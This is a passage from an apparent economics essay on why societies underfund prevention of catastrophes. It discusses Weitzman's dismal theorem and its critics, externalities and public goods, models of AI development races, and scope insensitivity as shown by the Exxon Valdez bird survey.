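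This example has one catastrophe with one probability, so it has no fat tail. The answer is large because λ is very high and the probability is not especially small. If the probability were one in a million and λ were 1,000, society would pay only 0.1 percent of its consumption, almost exactly the expected loss.

### Nordhaus on the theorem's conditions

William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who built DICE, a widely used model of the economics of climate change, was an early critic. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about how analysts choose probability distributions, but found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude a wide range of uncertain situations.

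Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, illustrated the problem with building codes. Suppose planners consider only earthquakes with at least a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and decide to ban building within 100 meters of a fault. They then repeat the analysis, including rarer and rarer earthquakes. Usually the best distance soon stops changing much. But under what Nordhaus calls strong tail dominance, it keeps growing, to 200 meters, then 400, then 1,000, and no best policy exists. The dismal theorem describes this case, and Nordhaus argued that the theorem requires both a very fat tail and a utility function that falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

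He found that kind of utility function unrealistic. If deflecting a killer asteroid cost $10 trillion, a society with this utility function would pay it however small the chance of an impact, even 10⁻²⁰. Weitzman's floor prevents this result. With λ = 1,000 and a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, society would pay only one ten-millionth of its consumption.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, agreed that nobody would pay 100 percent of output. Analysts can always remove the infinity by changing the utility function or cutting off the distribution, but he argued that the result is then a large number that depends heavily on how they removed it. In his view, the infinity formally expresses that sensitivity.

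Nordhaus also disputed Weitzman's use of the climate evidence. Weitzman took 22 published studies of climate sensitivity and found the level that each gave a 5 percent chance of exceeding. These levels averaged about 7°C. After roughly allowing for carbon escaping from thawing soils, he estimated a 5 percent chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1 percent chance above 20°C. Nordhaus objected that averaging these upper limits is wrong if the studies use different data, because a study with 10 observations has a much higher upper limit than one with 10,000 and so has far too much influence on the average. Weitzman replied that most climate scientists regard the studies as different models, not repeated samples, and that he would still be worried if Nordhaus's correction cut the 5 percent to 2 percent.

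Nordhaus also used 400,000 years of carbon dioxide and temperature records from an Antarctic ice core to estimate that doubling carbon dioxide could not cause more than about 12°C of warming. A firm physical limit would rule out an infinite tail in temperature. Weitzman had already granted such a limit for the sake of argument in his original paper. He replied that nobody knows how much damage extreme warming would do, so the loss of welfare could still be practically unlimited.

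Nordhaus studied the size of economic collapses using changes in output over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than 50 percent in 1.1 percent of the observations. He concluded from how quickly deeper declines became rarer that E[M] would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which he considered higher than people's normal aversion to risk.

This evidence is weakest for the largest declines, which matter most. For declines of more than 70 percent, Nordhaus estimated a fatter tail, which lowers the threshold in his formula to about 3.4. That is within the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, gives for research in macroeconomics and finance. The records also cover single countries that could trade with the rest of the world or receive aid from it, which would not be possible in a global collapse.

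Nordhaus's most important objection for spending decisions is that Weitzman's theorem does not include any policy. A fat tail does not affect how much to spend on a risk that spending cannot reduce, such as an impact from the largest asteroids, if nothing can stop them.

Other economists added that an infinite value for the first extra unit does not justify giving up everything. Someone dying of thirst might give almost anything for the first cup of water, but not for the hundredth. Millner (2013) confirmed in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* that the best amount to set aside for the future is less than everything, if society can send a guaranteed amount forward.

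But he doubted that it can. Cutting emissions improves the odds without guaranteeing anything, so Millner built a version of the model in which spending only makes the tail thinner. Suppose that the probability density of warming T falls as 1/T^g and consumption falls as 1/T^γ. Expected welfare is finite only if

g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

If γ is 2, as in DICE, and g is 2, as in one simple model of climate feedbacks, then η has to be below 1.5. With a steeper damage estimate from Weitzman, η has to be below 1.15. Weitzman used an η of 2, so the theorem can apply to policy choices.

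Millner was less convinced by Weitzman's explanation of where the fat tail comes from. Another common way to represent ignorance about s, the principle of maximum entropy, gives a prior with an exponential tail, and the posterior then has a thin tail too. Extreme warming would also take a very long time to arrive, so in a simple climate model warming by any given date has an upper limit. Millner still thought the theorem's broad message survived, because the limit rises over time and consumption could reach zero at a high but finite temperature.

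Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagreed about whether society could wait for better evidence and then change course. Weitzman argued that the climate responds too slowly for this to be safe. About 35 percent of any carbon dioxide added to the atmosphere remains after 100 years, and about 20 percent after 1,000. For other technologies, the value of waiting would also depend on whether a warning came early enough and whether anyone could reverse the damage.

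### Pindyck on thin-tailed risks

The economist Robert Pindyck accepted that climate risks may well have fat tails but denied that this settles how strict policy should be. He agreed that marginal utility should become very large as consumption approaches zero, but saw no reason for it to become infinite.

Pindyck used a simple model in which consumption is 1/(1 + T) after warming of T degrees, so 10°C of warming destroys 91 percent of consumption. He compared a thin-tailed exponential distribution with a fat-tailed Pareto distribution, giving each about a 10 percent chance of warming above 4.5°C. With η = 2, expected marginal utility is 13 for the thin tail and infinite for the fat tail. Pindyck then assumed that marginal utility stops rising once warming passes some temperature. The table applies his formulas to several stopping points, expressed as shares of today's consumption.

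| Consumption at which marginal utility stops rising | Expected marginal utility, thin tail | Expected marginal utility, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 17% (5°C) | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 9% (10°C) | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 5% (20°C) | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 1% | 13.0 | 62.6 |
| 0.1% | 13.0 | 298 |

If marginal utility stops rising at 5°C, the thin-tailed risk justifies more spending than the fat-tailed one, because moderate warming is more likely under the thin-tailed distribution. That distribution gives a 36 percent chance of exceeding 2°C, compared with 23 percent for the fat-tailed one. If marginal utility keeps rising until consumption falls to 1 percent of today's level, the fat-tailed risk is almost five times as important. The last two rows only illustrate the arithmetic, because consumption would fall that far in Pindyck's model only at impossible temperatures.

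The stopping point plays the same role as Weitzman's floor. A 90 percent loss of consumption seemed catastrophic enough to Pindyck, and at that level the shape of the tail hardly matters, whereas it matters a great deal at the losses of 99 percent or more that Weitzman wanted analysts to consider. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how bad the worst outcome is. Weitzman later acknowledged that fat-tailed temperatures make little difference unless the damage at high temperatures is also severe.

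Pindyck still thought that if warming above 10°C would be catastrophic and had a significant probability, governments should act quickly, without waiting for economists to agree about tails. But his own estimates supported fairly modest action. In *Uncertain Outcomes and Climate Change Policy* (2012), he fitted thin-tailed distributions to published studies and found that society would generally pay less than 2 percent of its consumption to limit warming, unless he assumed extreme values or a substantially hotter climate.

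### Millner on valuing a catastrophe

Millner considered the utility function the weakest part of Weitzman's argument. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that an unbounded utility function gives meaningless answers for some gambles. Millner showed that a more general family of functions keeps expected welfare finite even with a fat tail, and that for plausible parameter values, extreme outcomes then have relatively little effect on policy.

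This solves the mathematical problem but leaves the harder question of how much a society should value avoiding catastrophe. Surveys of what individuals would pay may not answer it. Millner found that even if every person's utility has a lower limit, some reasonable ways of combining their preferences give a social welfare function with no lower limit. A tiny minority of extremely risk-averse people can then determine the result.

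A catastrophe also changes how many people there are, which complicates the argument. According to Millner, Weitzman and his critics implicitly judged outcomes by average well-being, which ignores the number of survivors. Millner preferred critical-level utilitarianism, in which an additional life makes the world better only if its well-being exceeds a certain level. In his analysis, this reduces the weight of catastrophes in the total. Posner doubles the death toll for human extinction, which has the opposite effect, so the choice of population ethics can raise or lower the weight of catastrophes.

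### Comparing precautions and catastrophes

An infinite expected loss gives no basis for choosing between two precautions, because the expected loss stays infinite whether a precaution halves the probability of catastrophe or reduces it by a millionth. It also gives no basis for deciding which of two catastrophes deserves more money, since both expected losses would be infinite.

Precautions may also carry fat-tailed risks. Weitzman asked how to weigh the tail risk of climate change against the tail risks of nuclear power, storing carbon in the ocean floor, and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to cool the planet). He also asked whether his reasoning, taken too literally, would halt all progress, and admitted that he did not know the full answers.

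Weitzman listed biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, strangelets, pandemics, runaway computer systems and nuclear proliferation as possible disasters on a comparable scale. He compared some of them with climate change using ordinary evidence about each risk. He thought an asteroid disaster was thousands of times less likely than a climate catastrophe over the next two centuries, because astronomers know a good deal about asteroids' orbits and how often they have struck. He also worried less about genetically modified crops, because nature has already tried countless mutations and few help a plant survive in the wild.

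The argument about crops does not extend to all of biotechnology. Breeders select crops for traits people find useful, while an attacker could select a pathogen for its ability to spread and kill. Weitzman did not analyze runaway computer systems. For a new technology, n in his model would be small, which is when uncertainty about the extremes matters most. But a small n does not show that a catastrophe is likely, and his model does not give its probability.

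Weitzman advised researchers to spend less effort refining the most likely forecasts and more finding out how fat the tail is, what would make it thinner, and how much that would cost. This advice makes sense even if the expected loss is finite, and unlike the theorem, it leads to projects that a government can compare.

### How uncounted tails could lower spending

An analysis that leaves out the tail understates the benefit of prevention. In the example in which the chance of a loss greater than x is 1/x, an analyst who ignores losses above 1,000 reports an expected loss of 6.9. She would reject a program that costs 10 and removes the whole risk, even though it would be worth 13.8 if she counted losses up to a million.

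Many analysts estimate risks by Monte Carlo simulation, which averages many randomly drawn outcomes and can miss the tail. In the same example, half of the 13.8 comes from losses above 1,000, but a simulation with 1,000 draws would produce only one such loss on average. Weitzman warned that climate simulations have this weakness, and that analysts often make it worse by deliberately cutting off extreme values.

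A mild damage function has a similar effect. In one version of DICE, 10°C of warming reduces output by 19 percent. Weitzman pointed out that if the economy grows by 2 percent a year for two centuries, this loss would leave people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. That is the same as annual growth falling from 2 percent to 1.9 percent, which makes a climate that nobody has ever lived in look like a minor setback. Weitzman acknowledged that Nordhaus had not intended the formula for such high temperatures.

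These omissions can explain low spending only where governments base their budgets on such analyses. Stone doubted that regulators follow them at all, and Posner's explanation of the missing tsunami warnings doesn't involve a faulty calculation. If a government spends less than is supported even by an analysis that leaves out the tail, the omission cannot explain that shortfall.

Asteroids are a useful test of whether the case for more spending depends on fat tails, because Weitzman thought the probabilities of impacts were fairly well known. Posner's case for spending more on the 2-kilometer asteroid did not depend on a fat tail, and neither did Shulman and Thornley's case for their package.

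Ignoring tail risks can also lead to overspending. If an analyst leaves out the worst outcomes of a precaution, such as the side effects of geoengineering, the precaution will look safer than it is, and a government that trusts the analysis may spend too much on it.

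## Externalities and public goods

An analyst can account for all of a risk's extreme outcomes and still recommend too little spending if her employer would bear only a small part of the loss. Unlike Posner's point about low probabilities, this explanation for underfunding doesn't require anyone to make a mistake.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. If a laboratory saves money by keeping a worn air filter and a pathogen escapes into the town, the town's illness is an externality. A public good, such as a lower chance of a pandemic, is something that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person's use does not reduce for others. Free riding is leaving others to pay for a public good, as Posner described countries doing.

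An externality is a side effect of a decision, a public good is a kind of good, and free riding is a way of behaving. One can occur without the others. Workshop smoke that bothers only one neighbor is an externality, but that neighbor could pay the workshop to stop, and nobody else could free ride on the deal. A published method for making AI systems safer is a public good even if its inventor never put anyone at risk. The remedies also differ. A tax or a court can make a firm pay for the harm it causes, but neither produces a safety method that nobody has a reason to fund.

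Zeckhauser described catastrophes as situations in which one party imposes risk on many, but he noted that many people can also cause a catastrophe together. In the AIDS epidemic, each person who didn't use a condom slightly raised everyone's risk, and fewer people used condoms than would have been best for the group. Economists often propose charging people for the harm they impose on others, but Zeckhauser thought this solution far too simple for such cases.

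### Samuelson's condition

When people buy an ordinary good such as bread, each person buys until another loaf is worth only its price to him. A public good works differently because everyone receives the same unit at once. Paul Samuelson showed that its value is therefore the sum of what it is worth to each person, and that the right amount satisfies

MRS₁ + MRS₂ + … + MRSₙ = MRT

Here the marginal rate of substitution (MRS) is how much money a person would give up for one more unit of the public good, and the marginal rate of transformation (MRT) is how much society must give up to produce that unit.

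Suppose a warning siren costs $20,000 and each of a village's 1,000 households would pay $50 for it. The siren is worth $50,000 to the village, so the village should build it. But no household would buy it alone for a $50 benefit, and each may hope its neighbors will pay. The marginal test for underfunding is equivalent to Samuelson's condition, as long as the expected loss includes everyone's losses.

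### How much one firm would spend

A simple model shows how large the shortfall can be. Suppose that a firm's technology will cause a disaster with probability P₀ if the firm spends nothing on safety. Spending S lowers the probability to P₀e^(−kS), where k measures how effective the money is. If the firm would lose V in the disaster, its total cost is

S + P₀e^(−kS)V

As before, this is lowest where the next dollar prevents exactly one dollar of loss, here the firm's own, so kP₀Ve^(−kS) = 1. Solving for S gives

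S = ln(kP₀V)/k

For society the calculation is the same, except that the loss is L, which includes everyone's losses, and the best spending is ln(kP₀L)/k.

In this invented example, P₀ is 1 percent and k is 0.5 per $1 billion, so each additional billion removes about 39 percent of the remaining probability. The firm's own loss would be $1 trillion and society's would be $1,000 trillion, the value of 100 million lives at $10 million each. The firm's best choice is to spend $3.2 billion, and society's is to spend $17.0 billion. The firm's spending cuts the probability to 0.2 percent, which still leaves society with an expected loss of $2 trillion. The next dollar would prevent $1,000 of that loss. At $17.0 billion, the probability is 2 in a million and the next dollar would prevent one dollar of loss.

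The firm spends nothing if kP₀V is 1 or less, which with these numbers means it has $200 billion or less to lose. Its first dollar on safety would save it at most a dollar but would save society $5,000. A firm may also spend nothing because safety work is expensive. If k were only 0.1, the firm with $1 trillion to lose would spend nothing, while society's best choice would rise to $69 billion.

In this example, society's loss is a thousand times the firm's, but society's best budget is only about five times the firm's. With the constant elasticity of risk used earlier to check Posner's method, and an elasticity of one, the best budget rises with the square root of the loss, so society would spend about 32 times as much as the firm. The firm spends too little in both cases, but the size of the shortfall depends on how the risk responds to spending.

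*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a similar formula but assumes that some of the risk will remain however much people spend. In its model, everyone spends the same amount, and the risk depends on the total. It therefore shows how much selfish people would want to spend if they all paid together. Someone deciding alone would choose very differently. In the invented example, a person's first dollar lowers the probability of disaster by 5 in a trillion. If she values her life at $10 million, she gains only $0.00005 from spending the dollar, so she keeps it. If she spent it, the 100 million people who would die in the disaster would together gain $5,000.

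### Countries and generations

The same arithmetic applies to countries. Suppose ten equal countries would each lose $100 trillion in the disaster, and only their total spending matters. Each country wants the total to reach $12.4 billion, because beyond that point another dollar saves it less than a dollar. If nine countries have spent that much between them, the tenth spends nothing. No country has a reason to raise the total to $17.0 billion. The table shows what happens when more parties share the same $1,000 trillion loss equally.

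| Parties sharing the loss | Loss to each | Total spending | Probability of disaster that remains | Loss prevented by the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 trillion | $17.0 billion | 0.0002% | $1 |
| 10 | $100 trillion | $12.4 billion | 0.002% | $10 |
| 100 | $10 trillion | $7.8 billion | 0.02% | $100 |
| 1,000 | $1 trillion | $3.2 billion | 0.2% | $1,000 |
| 5,000 | $0.2 trillion | nothing | 1% | $5,000 |

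Countries differ in how much they stand to lose, and in this model the one with the most to lose pays for everything. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population. If it bore 4 percent of the loss, it would want total spending of $10.6 billion, while a country bearing 1 percent would want only $7.8 billion. The smaller country can therefore leave the spending to the United States, which would harm itself by refusing to pay.

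Free riding between countries therefore does not justify very low spending by a large country. If Shulman and Thornley are right that their package is worth its cost for Americans alone, free riding by other countries does not explain why the United States has not funded it.

A catastrophe that ended civilization would also harm future people, who can't pay, vote or sue. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that reducing the risk of human extinction is a global public good, and that most of its benefits go to future generations. Jones's model has a term for future people in the value of avoiding extinction, but he sets it to zero in his main calculation. In the invented example, doubling the loss to allow for future people, as Posner did, adds only $1.4 billion to the best budget, and multiplying it by a thousand adds $13.8 billion. A budget that is right for a society that ignores future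 people may be far too small once they are counted.

There is good evidence that institutions impose costs on later generations when nobody makes them pay. Zeckhauser's example is how the US government handled nuclear waste while it was building bombs. He expected the cleanup to cost more than $100 billion, and the agencies responsible had no incentive to consider that cost. Private firms dumped hazardous materials in the same period, and he saw no sign that their share prices reflected their future cleanup costs.

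### How separate efforts combine

The table assumes that only total spending matters. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in the 1980s that some public goods depend on the smallest contribution, and others on the largest. Scott Barrett later applied the distinction to international problems.

Reducing greenhouse gas emissions depends on the total effort of all countries, since a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Each country has a reason to let the others make the cuts, so free riding is worst for public goods of this kind.

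Hirshleifer's example of a weakest-link good was a dike around a low island, where each landowner builds the section along his own shore. The sea comes in at the lowest section, so no owner gains by building higher than his neighbors, and none can rely on their sections to make up for a low one of his own. The owners may all build high or all build low, depending on what they expect of each other. They mainly need reassurance that the others will build high, plus help for any neighbor who cannot afford his share. Eradicating a disease is similar, because one country where the virus still circulates can infect the rest again. The weak and corrupt governments on Posner's list do the most damage in this case, and rich countries have a selfish reason to pay for eradication there.

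The supply of a best-shot good depends only on the most successful effort. For example, one country could deflect an asteroid for everyone, or develop a vaccine that other countries copy. A rich country may supply such a good alone if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. Free riding then affects who pays much more than whether the good is supplied.

AI safety has features of both best-shot and weakest-link public goods. A method for keeping a powerful AI system under control would be a best-shot good, because one laboratory could find it and publish it for the others. But every laboratory building dangerous systems would have to use the method, which makes its use closer to a weakest-link good. One rich government could pay for the research on its own, but it could not make foreign laboratories use the results, and they might refuse if the method slowed them down against competitors.

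### Cutting safety to win a race

The firm in the model above had no rivals. Economists and AI researchers have also built models in which several developers compete to finish first and safety work slows them down.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of a race to build AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

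If the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the second team can overtake a leader who chooses safety s by choosing a little less than s − Δ. Overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The second team overtakes if s is greater than Δ/e, so Δ/e is the most safety the leader can choose without losing. With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With the same lead and enmity of 0.4, the chance falls to 50 percent. If the lead is at least as large as e, the leader can choose complete safety and still win.

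*Racing to the precipice* also reports that extra teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Information about who is ahead can increase it too, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can tell how much safety it must give up to win.

These results depend on who suffers in a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that Armstrong and his colleagues assume a disaster affects every firm equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that only the unsafe developer bears the risk. Safe developers in its model pay an extra cost and move more slowly, so a developer may still choose to be unsafe. But that developer is mainly risking its own prospects, so this part of the model contains no externality.

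If the prize is large enough, firms may give up nearly everything they hoped to gain. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how each company's cuts to safety push the others to cut, until winning is barely worth it. In a more recent model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms in markets above a certain size race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, even though reaching it has negative expected value for them.

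*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the risk of a shared disaster does not make competitors slow down, however large the disaster would be. The clearest case is when a rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. The disaster is then just as likely whoever deploys first, so the decision depends only on the advantage of being first.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a different conclusion. Two firms choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. At low levels of risk, the firms race. At intermediate levels, they may either race or keep pace with safety, and at high levels they always keep pace. The conclusion differs because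 restraint lowers the risk in this model. Each firm can also see what the other is doing and respond at once, so neither gains much by rushing ahead. If firms can hide their progress for a while, restraint becomes harder to sustain.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms care only about their profits, so restraint that suits them may still be dangerous for everyone else. Two evenly matched firms gain more from racing forever than from keeping pace with safety if the effective yearly risk of disaster is below (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed and α − β is how fast both firms' profits grow when both race. Suppose, for illustration, that profits grow by 20 percent a year and safety progresses at half the top speed. The firms would then prefer racing at any risk below 10 percent a year, even if they could make a binding agreement to slow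 down. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to support if firms cared about society's losses.

Governments face a similar choice. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), each country either pauses completely or races with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and self-interest can lead both to pause if the advantage of winning is not too great. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the view that the United States should race out of national self-interest has severe problems, even on many of its supporters' own assumptions.

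### Separating the externality from the prize

None of these models shows how much of the danger comes from the externality and how much from competition for the prize. Gan (2026) tried to separate them in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models three AI laboratories during a takeoff period, when AI systems advance from automating the engineering work of AI research to outperforming top human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its systems more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three, but each counts only a third of the danger its own research adds. Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of a commercial prize.

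| Conditions in Gan's model | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories race | 50% | 75% |
| Each laboratory counts all the danger it adds, but the prize still rewards speed | 3.1% | 33% |
| The prize does not reward speed, but each laboratory counts a third of the danger | 0.33% | 12% |
| One rule sets the same share for all three | 0.06% | 6% |

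Removing either the prize or the externality slows the laboratories greatly. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives every advantage of speed, including the chance of the prize, three times as much weight relative to that danger. The two forces therefore multiply each other, and each one's share of the gap between racing and a common rule depends on which one Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the gap. If racing carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the prize accounts for 44 percent, less than the externality.

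These figures rest on assumptions, not measurements of real laboratories. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the prize so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research, so his results show how strong a prize it would take to produce that behavior. He also judges the common rule by the laboratories' own interests and leaves out the public's losses, so a rule designed for society as a whole could be stricter.

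Gan's model also suggests that one careful laboratory can do little alone. If one of the three adopts the common rule's research share, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. Devoting more computing power to safety helps, but the laboratories use some of the gain to speed up capability research. When Gan raises every laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the racing laboratories increase capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to about 54 percent. With the same safety share under a common rule, the probability is about 4 percent.

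Most of these models assume that a leader wins something valuable and lasting. An article in Lawfare disputes this, arguing that competition in AI has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy new knowledge, and that AI products have few of the network effects that would let an early leader dominate the market. In Gan's model, making the prize depend half as strongly on arriving early reduces capability research from 50 to 8 percent of computing power and the probability of catastrophe to 49 percent. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in his model they would slow to the pace of the common rule. But laboratories keep secrets, and publishing everything would also help foreign rivals.

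The assumption that safety work slows a developer down is also questionable. Laboratories use the same chips for capability research, safety research and serving customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a laboratory that takes the extra computing power for safety from serving customers, so it loses revenue but its capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. In the paper's main example, giving up 11.5 percent of the services customers would receive during the takeoff period cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent.

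There is little evidence from real decisions. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. That agrees with the race models. But the players bore the risk themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when most of the harm would fall on others.

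### Private reasons to pay for safety

Firms already pay for some kinds of safety because their customers want it. A travel agency, for example, does not want a chatbot that gives customers bad legal advice about canceling a booking. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models an AI company that sells access to its system to competing businesses such as travel agencies, which pay for any accidents. Competition generally leads these businesses to invest more in safety than would maximize their industry's profits. The AI company may invest too little because its fees do not capture all the value its safety work creates for them.

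Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but excludes catastrophic risks, and customers are in a much weaker position to pay for protection against those. Zeckhauser compared workplace accident risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Workers can see bad working conditions every day, but at either level of risk they will probably never see the accident, so an employer can skimp on preventing it more easily than on visible comforts. Similarly, a customer choosing between two AI companies can tell which chatbot is rude, but not which company is more likely to lose control of a system.

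An accident can also damage a whole industry's reputation. After lawsuits over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, its manufacturer set up a $3 billion compensation fund. Zeckhauser reports that every other American maker of similar devices then withdrew from the market, although there was no evidence that their products carried excess risk. AI companies therefore have a reason to care about each other's safety, and possibly to set standards together. But the damage to rivals is another externality, because a company will not count it when deciding how careful to be.

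A firm that faces ruin has strong reasons of its own to reduce risk. In the earlier example, the firm with $1 trillion to lose removes four-fifths of the risk without any law requiring it. Its executives and employees might also die in the disaster. If there were 10,000 of them and each valued their life at $10 million, this would add $100 billion to the firm's loss and about $0.2 billion to its safety spending. But once a firm is judgment-proof, the threat of a larger court award gives it no further reason to spend on safety.

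*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models private investors who each own so little of the industry that they treat the overall risk of an AI disaster as something they cannot affect. This can lead them to build too much AI capacity, but in one case they build less than a planner who accounted for the risk would choose. An externality in AI risk does not by itself show that society is building AI too fast, because the same investors may also ignore benefits to other people.

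A few large firms also bear more of the harm they cause than many small ones would. In Gan's main version of the model, two laboratories spend 11 percent of their computing power on capability research, three spend 50 percent, and four spend 95 percent, the most the model allows. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues likewise found that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it from safety toward speed, and that consolidation can sometimes improve welfare. The effect of adding firms on each one's behavior is less certain. If every new laboratory brings its own danger, Gan finds that each may do less capability research as their number grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated, which run from one to five laboratories.

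Merging the AI laboratories into a single company would end the race between them, but that company would still count only its own losses, not the public's. It would also have the power to charge more. An agreement among laboratories to slow down raises a similar concern. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of slowing AI development have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms' profits.

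## Scope insensitivity and the neglect of small probabilities

Errors of judgment are another possible explanation for underfunding, separate from externalities and free riding. Some voters may respond to a disaster that would kill a hundred million people much as they respond to one that would kill a million, or treat a 1 percent chance as no chance. Such voters give their governments little reason to prepare for the largest risks.

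### What scope insensitivity is

People are scope insensitive when they would pay about the same to prevent a harm regardless of the number of victims. Economists test for weak scope sensitivity, which means paying more to prevent a larger harm, and strong scope sensitivity, which means paying roughly in proportion to the harm's size. *Estimating a constant WTP for a QALY*, a study of how people value better health, uses both tests but predicts proportional payment only for small changes. Cost-benefit analysis assumes strong scope sensitivity when it multiplies the number of deaths by the value of a statistical life.

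However, the best budget need not be proportional to the harm. In the earlier example of the firm and society, a loss a thousand times as large justified only about five times the spending. Scope insensitivity is an error in valuing prevention, so a small budget alone does not show that anyone has made that error.

A flat response can also be reasonable if extra units of something matter less, as a fifth smoke detector matters less than the first, but this reasoning does not fit the prevention of losses well. If a bird matters less when birds are plentiful, each further death should matter more than the last. Zeckhauser described an experiment that the economist Peter Diamond had designed to expose this conflict. Diamond planned to ask people how much they valued different numbers of birds in an area, and how much they would pay to save different numbers from a threat. Experts expected the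 value of extra birds to diminish in both sets of answers, which would make the two sets inconsistent.

Neglect of small probabilities is a separate error from scope insensitivity because it concerns how likely a harm is. A person might accept that a pandemic has a 1 percent chance of happening, and so not neglect the probability, but still offer the same sum to prevent it whether it would kill a million people or a hundred million.

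Lack of imagination is a separate problem. Posner spoke of the effort needed to take a weird hazard seriously, but the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, reviewing his book for Issues in Science and Technology, thought people could picture these disasters because films had shown them many. He read Posner as arguing that the difficulty lies in grasping their probabilities.

### The bird survey

The best-known evidence of scope insensitivity came out of a legal dispute over the tanker Exxon Valdez, which spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989. Exxon expected the authorities to claim damages for wildlife that most Americans would never see. Economists estimate such losses by contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something nobody sells. Exxon hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute, a nonprofit research organization, to investigate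 the method.

Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, 1992) surveyed 1,205 shoppers at two malls in and near Atlanta. The questionnaire described migratory waterfowl that died after landing in waste-oil ponds in the central United States. A proposed regulation would require the owners to cover the ponds with wire netting, raising the price of oil products and most other goods. The shoppers wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year for the regulation. Each saw one of three versions of the questionnaire, which differed only in the number of deaths the netting would prevent.

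| Bird deaths prevented each year | Usable answers | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

The $8 difference in willingness to pay between the smallest and largest numbers of birds could easily be due to chance. The answers varied so widely that the data are consistent with a true difference anywhere from about −$21 to +$37. People might therefore pay up to 45 percent more to save a hundred times as many birds, but the survey results rule out anything close to a proportional increase.

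Diminishing value cannot explain why households offered about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. Even 200,000 deaths were only about 2 percent of the region's 8.5 million migratory waterfowl. If the value of the population rose with the logarithm of its size, so that each additional bird added less value, saving 200,000 birds would still be worth about 101 times as much as saving 2,000. Limited household budgets are a better explanation, because a family that offered $80 for 2,000 birds could hardly offer $8,000 for 200,000. But budgets did not prevent families asked about 2,000 birds from offering 80 cents, which would have been in proportion to $80 for 200,000.

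Exxon paid for the survey, although Desvousges and colleagues said the company did not pressure them over what to study. They also left out 350 of the 1,205 answers, mostly because the shoppers gave no figure or entered zero as a protest, but other ways of cleaning the data led to the same conclusion.

The wording matters more. Each version gave the deaths both as a number and as a share of all the birds, and the three shares were "much less than 1 percent," "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent." Shoppers who paid attention mainly to the percentages saw three small figures. In early trials, many participants had also tried to guess what the program would cost instead of what it was worth to them. The team changed the wording to discourage this, but shoppers who still did so had good reason to give the same answer whichever version they read, because netting a pond costs the same however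 many birds land on it.

A companion survey compared a program for small oil spills with one that also covered large spills, and produced similar results. The bird survey had far more influence. In 1993, an expert panel that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had set up to review contingent valuation cited the bird survey and decided that researchers who use such surveys to claim damages must show that the answers vary with the size of the harm.

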